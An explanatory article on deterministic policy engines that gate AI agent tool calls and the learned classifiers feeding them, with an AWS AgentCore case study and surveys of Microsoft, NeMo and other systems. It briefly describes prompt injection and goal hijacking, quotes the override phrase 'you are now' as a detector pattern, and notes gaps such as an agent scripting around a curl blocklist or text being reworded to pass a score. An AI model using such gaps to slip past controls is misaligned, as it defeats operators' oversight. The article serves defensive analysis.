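# Learned classifiers beneath deterministic AI policy engines

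## How a policy engine decides and where a classifier enters

A policy engine is software that applies written rules to a proposed action and decides whether to allow it, block it, or escalate it to a person. The idea comes from access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may open or change what. The US Department of Defense was already using access control in the 1960s and 1970s. Companies now also put policy engines in front of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email client or a payment system. An agent can misread a request or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a policy engine from Google, gives a simple example of why each call needs checking. An agent may properly send money when the user has asked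 it to issue a refund, but the same action is theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox.

Many rules test facts that a computer can look up, such as the amount of a payment. Others test whether a message is abusive, a document contains personal data, or a command has a malicious purpose. The engine can't look these up, so it relies on a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to assign a category or score to an input. The rules stay the same, but the engine's decision now also depends on the classifier's output.

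### From proposal to verdict

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles complaints. A customer writes in about a broken kettle, and the agent proposes one tool call that would refund $180 on order 4417 and send the customer a reply. The shop has two rules. The agent may refund up to $200 if it is working for the support team and the order belongs to the customer who complained. It may not send any reply that scores above 0.8 for abusiveness.

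The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard names for the parts that handle this call. A policy enforcement point sits between the agent and the tool and holds the call until it receives a decision. A policy decision point makes that decision by evaluating the rules, using facts that a policy information point retrieves. Staff write, test and store the rules through a policy administration point, which plays no part in the individual call.

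The enforcement point and the decision point often come from different suppliers, so they need a common message format. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines one. A request contains a subject (the agent), an action (refund), a resource (order 4417) and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. The answer is true or false, with no third value for "escalate". A decision point that requires stronger proof of identity returns false and attaches an instruction specifying what proof would be enough.

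A request can be very short, which leaves the information point to fetch most of the data. In the example in *Minimal vs Fully Qualified Access Requests* (2023), the request contains only that Alice wants to approve transaction 123. The information point has to fetch her job title, department and approval limit from the personnel system, and the transaction's owner and amount from the finance system. For the kettle, it would fetch the order's owner, send the text of the reply to the classifier and return the score.

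The decision point then combines the rules, which may conflict. Cedar, a policy language that Amazon developed, blocks by default and lets one matching prohibition override every permission. Under that scheme, the refund rule permits the kettle call, which goes through unless the reply scores above 0.8. The engine records the outcome and waits for the agent's next proposal. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes this loop for every step of a task, along with a small running record of how sensitive the data has been so far, whether anyone has given approval, and how many steps the agent has taken. Later decisions can therefore depend on what the agent did earlier.

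### Facts to look up and facts to infer

The $180 is a field in the tool call, and the agent's role is an entry in a directory. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists facts of this kind as the ones its own agent rules can test: user identity and roles, access scopes, and tool inputs such as amounts and regions. If one of these records is wrong, someone can open it and correct it, but no field records abusiveness.

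*AgentTrust* (2026) tested whether more rules would help. The researchers hand-wrote extra rules for cloud-computing commands while consulting the development examples, but made no progress on the categories where danger depends on meaning. Harmful and harmless commands in those categories had the same wording, so any pattern that caught an attack also caught the harmless command. Even a rule set that included terms from the test data reached only 47.6% overall. Lists of forbidden words or command patterns still work where the danger is a stable string of characters. Rules can also take over part of the judgement. Where a command was sending data was one of the factors the researchers' model-based judge used, and an operator who keeps a list of approved destinations can check that with a lookup instead.

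Access rules relied on inferred facts well before AI agents existed. The 2014 guide by Hu and colleagues mentioned that automated scanning tools may label documents, and that a measure of confidence in a label may be an input to the decision. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019), in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems*, give the credit score as an example of a fact computed by a formula. They also note that a wrong value leads to "an inappropriate access state" whether the cause is error, delay or malice. A classifier's mistakes have to be repaired differently, though. A clerk can correct Alice's approval limit by editing one entry, whereas if a classifier mistakes a blunt but polite reply for abuse, there is no entry to edit, and it will probably make the same mistake with other blunt replies.

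### The decision as a formula

The whole arrangement fits in one line:

D(x) = R(a(x), s(x))

Here x is the proposed action with all the information available to the system about it, a(x) is the list of fields the system reads directly, s(x) is the classifier's output, R is the rules, and D(x) is the verdict. In the shop, a(x) holds the team, the owner of the order and the amount, and s(x) is the abusiveness score. R returns "allow" if the team is support, the owner matches, the amount is at most 200 and s(x) is at most 0.8, and "block" otherwise. The rule layer consists of R and the program that evaluates it. The perception layer consists of the components that compute a(x) and s(x) from raw text and actions.

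Some recent systems are deliberately built this way. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns a policy written in ordinary prose into narrow questions that a small language model answers (s), exact functions that extract values from the input (a), and Python code that combines the results into a verdict (R).

In this formula, the classifier's score s(x) can change the verdict only when the looked-up fields a(x) leave it open. If the proposed refund is $500, for example, the shop's engine blocks it whatever the score. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes an enforcement point that tries explicit rules first, then matches content and the origin of data, and assesses meaning only if the earlier stages have not settled the case. A last stage handles whatever is still unresolved.

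How R uses the score matters just as much. In Sapien, a model may answer a question such as whether an outgoing email faithfully summarises a file, but its "yes" is required in addition to the policy's other conditions. Tiffany and colleagues note that hostile text may trick the model into a false "yes", but that the agent can still only read that one file and send one email to the address the user named. The check can only narrow what the policy permits. By contrast, a rule might block all shell commands unless a classifier labels them harmless. Even if that classifier is the same model with the same error rate, mistakenly labelling a command harmless would permit something the policy otherwise blocks.

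Reading R shows exactly how the verdict follows from a(x) and s(x), but not which replies score above 0.8, because that depends on s.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers give a score between 0 and 1, and the rule sets a threshold, the cut-off at which it treats the condition as true. The result can be a wrongful block (a false positive), which stops an acceptable action, or a missed violation (a false negative), which lets a forbidden one through.

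In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured both on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. The models tested included general-purpose language models and guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to label content as safe or unsafe. The table scales Hu's average error rates for three of the general-purpose models to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful items, assuming that a rule blocks whatever the model flags.

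| Model | Harmless, allowed | Harmless, blocked (wrongful block) | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed (missed violation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 728 | 272 | 925 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 152 | 848 | 923 | 77 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 902 | 98 | 459 | 541 |

Gemma and Llama miss almost the same number of harmful items, but Llama blocks about three times as many harmless ones. OLMo errs in the opposite direction, by letting harmful items through. Accuracy alone would not show these differences because it counts both kinds of error together.

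A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items is fair, but it doesn't represent ordinary traffic well. Suppose 1 message in 100 is harmful. Out of 100,000 messages, Gemma at these rates would rightly block 925 and wrongly block about 26,900, so only one block in thirty would be correct. The rate of wrongful blocks is surely lower in practice, because one of the seven test sets consists partly of harmless prompts written to provoke false alarms. But when violations are rare, even a modest rate of wrongful blocks means they far outnumber the rightful ones.

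Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 blocks fewer messages, which means fewer wrongful blocks but more missed violations. The threshold only has this effect if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 would therefore change almost nothing. When the researchers limited wrongful blocks to 1% of harmless items, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of violations it catches.

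The threshold also looks like a probability, and whether it is one depends on calibration: how closely scores match observed frequencies. Among items that a well-calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, about 80% are violations. The usual measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the N predictions into bins by confidence and takes, for each bin b, the gap between the share of correct answers acc(b) and the average confidence conf(b). The gaps are then averaged, with each bin counting in proportion to its n_b predictions:

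ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

A bin of predictions with average confidence 0.8, of which 60% turn out correct, has a gap of 0.2.

A classifier can be well calibrated without giving good verdicts, and vice versa. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo had the lowest calibration error (0.127) but let through more than half of the harmful items. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found the reverse in two guard models, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which were among the best at telling safe from unsafe but gave less reliable confidence figures.

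Recalibrating a classifier can change a rule's result even when the rule and the message stay the same. Hu divided each model's log-odds by a single number, a method known as temperature scaling, and cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. The verdicts stayed the same because Hu's models chose between two options, so the cut-off was 0.5, and the division leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. It can, however, move scores across a different cut-off, such as 0.8. With the divisor that suited OLMo, 2.7, a message that used to score 0.90 now scores about 0.69, which is below that threshold.

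### Four meanings of "deterministic"

In ordinary computing usage, a system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. AWS calls the policies in its agent product deterministic. Jans, an open-source identity project, uses the word in its documentation for an engine that will always return either allow or deny once the policies have passed validation. This guarantees that there will be an answer more than that the answer will be the same. People who see the word in a sales document may well also take it to mean that the system is fixed, so that its verdict on a given action will be the same in June as in March; that it is readable, so that a person can work out from the text what it will do; and that it is correct, so that its verdicts match what the policy was for.

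Even without a classifier, a policy engine can have some of these properties and lack others. In their 2014 guide, Hu and colleagues count it as an advantage that updating an attribute can change a decision from one request to the next without any change to the rules. If Alice's approval limit goes up, a request that failed on Tuesday can succeed on Wednesday. The engine's treatment of Alice can therefore change even though its rules are readable and it is deterministic. Exact code can also be wrong. In Tiffany and colleagues' tests, one condition looked for "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury", a mismatch that is enough to block a legitimate task every time it comes up.

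A frozen classifier is a file of numbers. The same text should get the same label every time if nobody replaces the file and the software around it takes the model's top answer instead of drawing one at random. Hu repeated the tests with three random seeds on 25 combinations of model and test set. The error rates hardly changed (the standard deviation was at most 0.012, and typically zero), and Hu describes the decisions as "effectively deterministic". The model's instructions must also stay the same. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the direction of the errors reversed in four cases out of twelve.

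A frozen classifier can be deterministic and still be wrong and impossible to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B, one of those steady models, flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it was for the writer to come out to their parents. Unless the model is changed, it will flag that sentence again. No one can read its roughly eight billion parameters to find out why, or to predict its answer on another sentence.

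"Learned" therefore describes where s came from, and "adaptive" describes whether it keeps changing. A classifier that a company trained two years ago and hasn't changed since is learned but not adaptive. A list of forbidden words is adaptive if staff edit it every morning, even though it isn't learned. A frozen s changes only when an operator retrains it, perhaps on the engine's own blocks and appeals, or a supplier puts a new model behind the old name. Either change makes D a different function while R stays the same.

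## A deployed rule that blocks on a violence score

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy is a policy engine that AWS sells to companies running AI agents. At first, its rules tested only facts a computer can look up. Since June 2026, they can also test a classifier's score, so the product is a good case for checking what "deterministic" covers in practice.

AWS released a preview in December 2025 and opened the product for general use on March 3, 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A company stores its rules in the engine and attaches the engine to a gateway that the agent's tool calls must pass through. In May, AWS explained its choice of Cedar as the rule language in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. AWS treats the language model inside an agent as untrusted, so it wanted something outside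 the model to enforce the limits. AWS writes that Cedar policies "always produce the same authorization decision for identical requests".

*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) appeared on June 17. Guardrails is AWS's set of classifiers for harmful content, attacks on an agent's instructions, and personal data. By August, AWS had released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. Dogwood rules can also use Guardrails scores.

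### The rule, piece by piece

In July, a consultant at the Japanese technology company Classmethod tried out the new feature. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, set up a small agent and used AWS's command-line tool to add a rule against violent content. The tool wrote the Cedar text itself. The rule opens with the word "forbid", then names one kind of call (a message to Jinno's agent) and one gateway. Its condition reads:

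```
BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(["VIOLENCE"], [context.input.prompt])
    ["VIOLENCE"].confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.2"))
```

The first line specifies the classifier, the category and the text to check, which is the "prompt" field of the incoming request. The second line gets the violence score and compares it with 0.2.

When a message arrives, the gateway holds it and asks the policy engine for a decision. The policy service then sends the text to InvokeGuardrailChecks, a scoring service that AWS launched in June 2026. It makes this call with temporary credentials borrowed from the gateway, so the gateway needs permission to use the classifier. The service inserts the returned score into the evaluation, and Cedar compares it with the rule's threshold. In NIST's terms, the gateway is the enforcement point, the Cedar evaluator is the decision point, and Guardrails acts as an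 information point. The agent takes no part in this process, and Jinno didn't have to change the agent's code to add the input check.

The engine blocks by default, so with only the forbid rule it would have blocked every message. Jinno therefore added a second rule that permits everything. With those two rules, the formula D(x) = R(a(x), s(x)) reduces to a check on the violence score. Any message to the agent goes through if its score is 0.2 or less, regardless of any looked-up facts.

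The engine also blocks when it can't get a score. Jinno found this out by writing a single rule for models from two providers. AWS's service accepted the rule, but the gateway then blocked every message to one of the providers, including harmless ones. According to the error message, a guardrail policy could not be evaluated because an attribute was missing, and the user should retry. Retrying probably would not have helped, because the problem seems to have been how the combined rule located the text. Splitting the rule in two fixed it.

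### What "greater than 0.2" means

In *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026), AWS says that the violence score measures how severe the content is, not the model's certainty. The rule calls this number a confidence score, so a reader could easily misread it as meaning that the classifier is more than 20% sure. Only the personal-data check returns a confidence. Expected calibration error needs a confidence, so it can't be applied directly to the violence score.

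The score also has only six possible values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. So "greater than 0.2" means 0.4 or more, and a threshold of 0.3 would have the same effect.

Jinno lists the default thresholds as 0.2 for harmful content, 0.4 for attacks on the agent's instructions and 0.2 for personal data. The tool uses these when the rule's author gives no number. The default rule for violence is fairly strict. It blocks from 0.4, the level at which AWS suggests a financial services application might block, whereas a creative writing tool might block only at 0.8. Jinno's rule would block a message in AWS's sample output that asks how to hack a bank, which scores 0.6 for violence although it doesn't mention hurting anyone.

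A second AWS tool translates rules from ordinary prose into Dogwood. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank's rule to reject any dispute filing whose description contains a Social Security number. The bank specified no confidence threshold, so the tool used the default, and the translated rule blocks the filing if the classifier's confidence is *at least* 0.2. The bank's compliance team might think they had banned Social Security numbers, when the rule blocks any text the classifier scores above zero.

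AWS tools generated both rules with the same default threshold of 0.2, but only one blocks at a score of 0.2. The table shows the results of four conditions at each possible score. The last two conditions come from AWS's instructions for choosing a threshold.

| Condition in the rule | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.2 | allow | block | block | block | block | block |
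| greater than 0.2 | allow | allow | block | block | block | block |
| greater than 0.65 | allow | allow | allow | allow | block | block |
| greater than 0.7 | allow | allow | allow | allow | block | block |

### Choosing a threshold in LOG_ONLY mode

AWS doesn't expect the defaults to suit everyone. Its *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting where the engine evaluates a rule on real traffic and records the result without acting on it. An operator can apply this mode to a single rule while the others keep blocking, or to the whole engine.

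The recommended procedure is to start with a plausible threshold, such as 0.7, and collect scores for days or weeks. If the operator has messages already labelled as harmless or malicious, they can calculate precision (the share of blocks that are correct) and recall at each threshold. Otherwise, they judge samples of high-, middle- and low-scoring messages by hand. The engine also counts the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed. AWS says that if this count stays at zero, enforcing the rule will not block current traffic.

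Following this advice is much better than turning on a default and waiting for complaints. But AWS's example ends with the operator lowering the violence threshold from 0.7 to 0.65, which changes nothing, as the table shows. To make the rule stricter, the operator would have to set the threshold below 0.6.

LOG_ONLY mode shows how scores vary between messages, but it doesn't show whether the same message would score differently if sent again, because each request is normally scored once. If a message could score either 0.2 or 0.4, the log shows only the score it got. Finding such messages requires sending each one repeatedly.

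### A sentence blocked three times out of four

Jinno first tested the rule on the agent. The gateway let "hello" through, blocked "i will kill you", and blocked a Japanese sentence that means roughly "I'm going to beat you to the ground". Jinno then put an equivalent rule in front of a language model hosted on Bedrock, with no agent in between. The gateway again blocked the English threat every time, including three times out of three in a final round. It blocked the Japanese sentence three times out of four.

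The test shows that the same text, sent to the same place under what Jinno presents as the same rule, got two different verdicts. Four calls are too few to estimate the chance of a block precisely. If each call had the same independent chance of being blocked, three blocks out of four would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 19% to 99% (the exact 95% interval). The test also can't show that the classifier is less reliable in Japanese, because the two sentences are different threats, and a threat to beat someone may score lower than a threat to kill.

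Jinno's explanation is that Guardrails is non-deterministic and that the score may have fluctuated around the threshold. This is plausible, but Jinno reports only the verdicts for the four calls, not the scores. The scale has six values, so the score would have had to move at least one full step, from 0.4 or more to 0.2 or less.

Some earlier measurements suggest that a borderline score is more likely. In June, Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, compared five pairs of roughly equivalent sentences in English and Japanese. The Japanese sentence scored lower in four pairs. "People like you do not deserve respect" scored 0.6 for insults in English and 0.2 in Japanese, so a rule that blocks insults above 0.2 would stop the English version and allow the Japanese one.

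Another possible explanation is that Jinno sent one of the four messages before the rule took effect. AWS notes that a new or updated rule takes a few seconds to come into effect, and a message sent during that gap would have gone through whatever its score. Sending the sentence to the scoring service a hundred times and recording each score would show whether the score varies.

### Whether identical requests get identical decisions

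AWS's statement from May is false if the request is only what the user sent, because the same request then got two decisions. If the request also includes the score, this result is consistent with the statement, because calls with scores of 0.4 and 0.2 are different requests and Cedar handled both as the rule says.

The first reading is probably what AWS meant. The May post appeared before Guardrails scores could enter a rule, and even then it was true only on this reading. One of its examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The same refund request can get different answers on day 89 and day 91, because the rule also tests the current time. Few people would call that rule unpredictable, since the customer can count the days. A violence score is harder to predict because nobody can work it out by reading the sentence. The operator has to run the classifier, and if Jinno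 is right about the fluctuation, one run isn't enough to know what the next will return.

The first reading is still useful in practice. If the operator records the score, an auditor can rerun the rule and confirm that 0.4 leads to a block. This would reveal a mistake in the rule layer, but not whether 0.4 was the right score for the sentence.

The May post also distinguishes two sources of facts. A customer's tier comes from a login token, which the language model can't alter, while the quantity in an order comes from the model's own tool call. A violence score fits neither group well. A separate classifier computes it, so the agent can't lower it directly, but whoever writes the text can reword it and try again.

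AWS's current documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, advertises "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees" on the same page that describes rules using content-safety scores. It bases this on the gateway, which intercepts every action outside the agent's code, however the agent was built. This is a real advantage, because an agent whose calls all go through the gateway can't avoid the check. But it guarantees only that the engine will apply the rule to every call, not that the classifier will return the same score for the same input.

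Even the part of the product that applies the rules can behave in ways that aren't visible in the rule text. Jinno also tried a rule that checks outgoing replies for personal data. The gateway has to hold back the whole reply to check it, so text that used to appear gradually arrived all at once after about ten seconds. The gateway kept holding replies back after Jinno deleted the rule, and stopped only when Jinno switched the engine to LOG_ONLY or replaced it with one that had never had such a rule.

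### Scores in rules that remember

Cedar evaluates each request on its own. Dogwood adds conditions about what the agent did earlier in the session, such as whether it got an approval within the last hour. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that existing Cedar policies work unchanged in Dogwood, although Cedar's formal analysis tools don't work on conditions about history.

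AWS calls sources that supply a signal while the engine is deciding "information providers", and Guardrails is its main example. A rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* combines all three kinds of condition. It permits a funds transfer only if the session's transfers over the past 24 hours total less than 60,000, the classifier finds no account number in the text, and the caller isn't in a blocked group. As in Tiffany and colleagues' design, the classifier can only narrow what this rule permits, because a clean result doesn't help a caller who fails either of the other conditions.

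When rules use session history, however, one wrong score can affect more than one decision. Dogwood's session history records a completed call as a "response" and a denied call as an "error", and a rule that requires a successful earlier step checks for a response. Suppose the shop with the broken kettle requires a supervisor's approval for refunds over $500. The agent's approval request quotes the customer's furious message, which a violence rule checks. If the message scores 0.4, the engine blocks the approval request. It then blocks the refund because the history contains no approval, even though the refund rule doesn't mention a classifier. If the message had scored 0.2, both calls could have gone through.

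### What the denial message leaves out

When the gateway blocks a message, the user gets a 403 error. In Jinno's test, the error message gave policy enforcement as the reason and included the policy's name, BlockViolence-gd7_fqgvwo. A user could tell from this that violence was the problem only because Jinno had chosen a descriptive name.

The message doesn't include the score, the threshold, the offending words, or instructions for appealing. Withholding the score makes some sense, because an attacker could use it to tell whether each rewording was getting closer to passing. But ordinary users also get no hint that a classifier was involved, so they can't tell a borderline judgement from a flat prohibition.

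The operator can see more, because the engine's monitoring data include scores and thresholds. According to AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks*, the reference page for the scoring service, a personal-data finding includes the position of the characters that triggered it. A violence finding has only a category and a number, without an explanation or the classifier's version. An operator who looks into a complaint can therefore confirm that the score was 0.4 and the threshold 0.2, but can't tell from the response what in the sentence produced the 0.4, or whether the classifier has changed since.

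## What product documents and surveys say about learned inputs to rules

AgentCore Policy is sold as deterministic but can act on a classifier's score. It is harder to establish how many other engines do the same, because vendors and researchers usually apply the word "deterministic" to the program that evaluates the rules. They often explain where the rules' inputs come from in another document or not at all.

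### What the May 2026 survey counted

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) is the widest review so far, covering 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins. Thirteen of the papers offer a way to write rules for an agent. Wang and colleagues state that 7 of the 13 use a deterministic engine, meaning an interpreter that applies the policy without calling the language model, but they name eight. Eight is probably correct, because the other five papers use different methods. Four have a second model check the agent, and one relies on hooks in the agent's software.

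Both numbers describe only the interpreter. The survey classifies each system by who writes the rules, how narrow they are, how the system enforces them, what format they take and when they can change. It has no category for the source of the facts that the rules use. One of the eight engines is NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, whose rules depend on a model's classification of what the user wants. So we can't tell from "7 of 13" how many engines use no learned inputs.

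In their survey, Wang and colleagues found deterministic engines in several coding assistants, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In 5 of the 14 products with written policies, they found rules given to the agent's own language model as instructions, with no separate engine to enforce them. They relied on public documentation, so they would have missed any classifier that a company didn't mention.

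### Microsoft's "semantic intent classifier"

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit, a free set of software packages for controlling agents, around the start of April 2026. The launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, promises "deterministic, sub-millisecond policy enforcement". It also matches ten known risks to features of the toolkit. Microsoft lists a "semantic intent classifier in the policy engine" against goal hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to pursue a different aim.

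mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, gives more detail on a Microsoft blog. The engine has a layer of pattern matching and a classifier that is supposed to detect dangerous goals "regardless of phrasing". When the classifier labels an action as destroying data, leaking data or gaining extra privileges, the engine can block it, send it to a person or lower the agent's trust level. Operators can edit the patterns and sensitivity thresholds in configuration files. Neither post explains whether anyone trained the classifier on examples.

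Other documents suggest that Microsoft's classifier consists of hand-written patterns. GitHub's *Agent Governance Patterns*, a file of instructions for coding assistants, includes a complete "semantic intent classification" program and links to a code repository owned by Imran Siddique, who created the toolkit. The program is a list of regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, each with a category and weight set by hand. Two of the categories, data exfiltration and privilege escalation, are also labels in Microsoft's classifier.

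The toolkit's detector for prompt injection (text that tries to override an agent's instructions) works the same way. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Injection Detection & Input Security*, it assigns a "confidence" of 0.9 to any text that matches a pattern for overriding instructions. The launch post listed the classifier as a defence against goal hijacking, but in a self-assessment Microsoft names blocked patterns as the main defence against that risk.

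The advertised speed also suggests that the classifier is more likely to be a list of patterns than a trained model. Microsoft says intercepting an action takes under 0.1 milliseconds, which is far too short for a call to a language model. A very small trained model could run in that time, though, and the documents don't settle the question.

If so, "regardless of phrasing" is a large overstatement. GitHub's program would flag "send all invitations to the team" as data exfiltration, because the match has a weight of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.7, but it would allow "forward the whole customer table to my private address". Microsoft's injection detector looks for the words "you are now", so even at its most permissive setting it would flag a message telling a customer "you are now enrolled in our rewards scheme", unless the operator has exempted the phrase.

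Patterns have advantages over a trained classifier. An operator who gets a complaint about the rewards message can find the pattern, see why it matched and change it. The pattern will also give the same result next month if nobody edits it. But whoever wrote the pattern chose its confidence score of 0.9, which isn't an estimate of how often such matches turn out to be attacks. A rule that tests "confidence of at least 0.7" looks the same whether a person or a trained model supplied the number.

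A wrong label from any kind of classifier can also affect more than the action it labels. According to mosiddi, the toolkit restricts an agent's abilities when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. If the toolkit counts every flagged action as a violation, a classifier that wrongly flags 2 in 100 harmless actions would cause it to restrict an agent that has done nothing wrong.

Little outside evidence about the classifier's accuracy was available at launch. Gooding (2026), in *Microsoft Releases Open Source Toolkit for AI Agent Runtime Security*, called it the hardest part of the toolkit to evaluate and noted that Microsoft had published no independent validation of it against real attacks.

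### Engines whose rules read only typed fields

Much of Microsoft's toolkit doesn't need to interpret text. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May, defines a condition as a field, an operator and a value. For example, "token_count gt 4096" is true when the agent has used more than 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The other operators test whether a value equals another, belongs to a list or matches a pattern. The specification's table of contents has no entry for an intent classifier.

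Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a version of the toolkit for another agent framework and advertises deterministic enforcement with "no model judgment involved". Its sample rules bar everyone from deleting files, let users search, and let an agent send email only while its call count is below five. A program can check these rules from the tool's name, the user's identity and a counter. If no rule applies, the engine blocks the call.

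Rules about a particular tool or resource are common in coding assistants. Wang and colleagues found them in 9 of 14 production policy layers. Claude Code, for instance, has a list that blocks commands such as curl, which transfers data over the internet. If such a rule is meant to stop data leaving the computer, it may fail, because an agent could write a short Python script that sends the data without curl. Restricting network connections would cover both routes, also without a classifier. Claude Code can also use the operating system's sandbox, which confines a program to the resources it has permission to use.

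Rules on typed fields can also cover several agents at once. Siddique (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, gives an example in which three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls to an outside service within a minute. Each agent might be within its own limit, but their combined 105 calls exceed the shared limit of 100, so the engine slows them down.

Even "intent" can be a typed field. In Siddique's example, an agent states before it starts that it plans to read a balance and transfer at most 1,000. A person or another system approves the plan, and the engine compares each later action with it, so no system has to infer what the agent intends. This only works if the agent can plan its actions in advance, and an agent that has already read an attacker's message might declare a harmful plan. The approval step is meant to catch such plans, and it relies on judgement, unlike the later comparisons.

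According to Siddique, Microsoft's Agent Framework filters the content that goes into and comes out of the model, while Microsoft's governance toolkit checks actions. A company that uses both could accurately call the toolkit's rules deterministic and still have a trained filter block some of its users' messages.

A typed field isn't always reliable. The amount in a transfer call is the amount the bank will send, so a rule that tests it is testing the actual size of the transfer. But the agent's language model fills in the "purpose" field in the same call and may get it wrong, so a rule can check that field's contents exactly and still rely on a false description.

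### How a classifier's score gets into a typed field

The Strands version lets developers write a small function, called a context enricher, that adds fields for the rules to test. The documented examples add the name of the computing environment and the customer account. A developer could just as easily add a toxicity score. The conditions would then look like this, with the first from the documentation and the second made up for illustration:

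```
conditions:
  session.call_count:
    lt: 5
  session.toxicity:
    lt: 0.8
```

These lines don't show that a program counted the first value and a model estimated the second. To check the claim that no model judgement is involved, an auditor would have to read the enricher's code as well as the policy file.

When a rule uses a learned input, it also matters what happens if the value is missing. Under Microsoft's draft specification, a condition that refers to a missing field is false, and the default action is "allow". If an operator writes "deny if toxicity is above 0.8" and the toxicity service stops returning scores, the rule doesn't apply, and the message goes through unless another rule blocks it. AgentCore, by contrast, blocks when it can't get a score.

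The specification requires the engine to deny an action if evaluation fails with an error, but a missing field doesn't count as an error. The operator can avoid the problem by setting the default to "deny" and writing "allow if toxicity is at most 0.8". This makes the same decisions as the original rule when the classifier works, and blocks the message when the score is missing.

### Intent matching, detectors and translation into logic

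The learned input is easier to see in NeMo Guardrails. A developer writes rules in its language, Colang, for what should happen when a user's message expresses a particular intent, and gives sample messages for each intent. A shop might give "I want my money back" as a sample refund request and write a rule that sends refund requests to a person. The toolkit matches new messages to the samples by meaning, which requires a trained model.

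Once the model has chosen an intent, the Colang rule determines what happens next, which is presumably why Wang and colleagues count the engine as deterministic. A reader can see that the rule depends on an intent, and can read the samples, but can't be sure how the model will classify "the kettle arrived in pieces, what now?", which could be a refund request or a question about repairs.

In Invariant Guardrails, from the security company Invariant Labs, a rule can call a detector, for example to check whether an outgoing message contains personal data. Jinno's AgentCore rule called the violence filter in much the same way. Readers can see from the detector's name that the rule needs more than a stored field, but they have to look at the detector to find out whether it uses patterns or a trained model.

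Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks, another AWS product, instead use a language model to translate ordinary text into logical statements. A solver, a program that works out what follows from such statements, then compares them with a formal policy. Suppose a policy gives parental leave to employees with at least 12 months of service, and a chatbot tells an employee who "joined last spring" that she qualifies. The solver can determine exactly whether 11 or 13 months is enough, but the language model first has to convert "last spring" into a number of months. If it gets this wrong, the solver will correctly apply the 12-month rule to the wrong length of service.

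The settings in AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningPolicyConfig* suggest this uncertainty. An operator names one or two policies and can set a confidence threshold between 0 and 1 for acting on violations. Such a threshold would be odd if the check used only logic. The policy's identifier can end in a number, apparently a version, so an operator can probably keep using the same version of a policy. The configuration has no equivalent setting for the version of the model that does the translation.

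### Drafting a rule once and labelling every request

A language model can also help write the rules, which creates a different risk from having it supply facts while the engine is running. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a system that does both. One model drafts a policy from a company's design documents, and security engineers review it. The approved policy becomes part of the instructions for a second model, which labels each input and output as within or outside the rules. The system then allows it, blocks it or raises an alert.

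They tested the drafting on a human resources application and a security operations application, comparing the results with policies that engineers had written by hand. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the required rules for the first application and 19% for the second. The engineers asked for changes to both drafts, and the company deployed them after small edits. Reviewing a draft is easier than writing a policy from scratch, but a reviewer may find it hard to notice a missing rule.

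Kholkar and Ahuja tested the labelling on 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application, including attacks. GPT-4o, the best of the three models they tried, labelled between 68% and 73% correctly. They describe the system's actions as deterministic because the model must answer in a strict format. That format guarantees that the label "outside the rules" leads to a block, but about three in ten of GPT-4o's labels were wrong.

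An engineer can correct a drafted rule by editing it, as with Alice's approval limit, but can't correct a model's wrong label that way. A drafting error can still do a lot of damage before someone notices it, because a missing rule affects every request it should have covered. Wang and colleagues cite a recall of 71% for rules that a language model wrote for AgentSpec, another research system, which means the model missed nearly three in ten of the necessary constraints.

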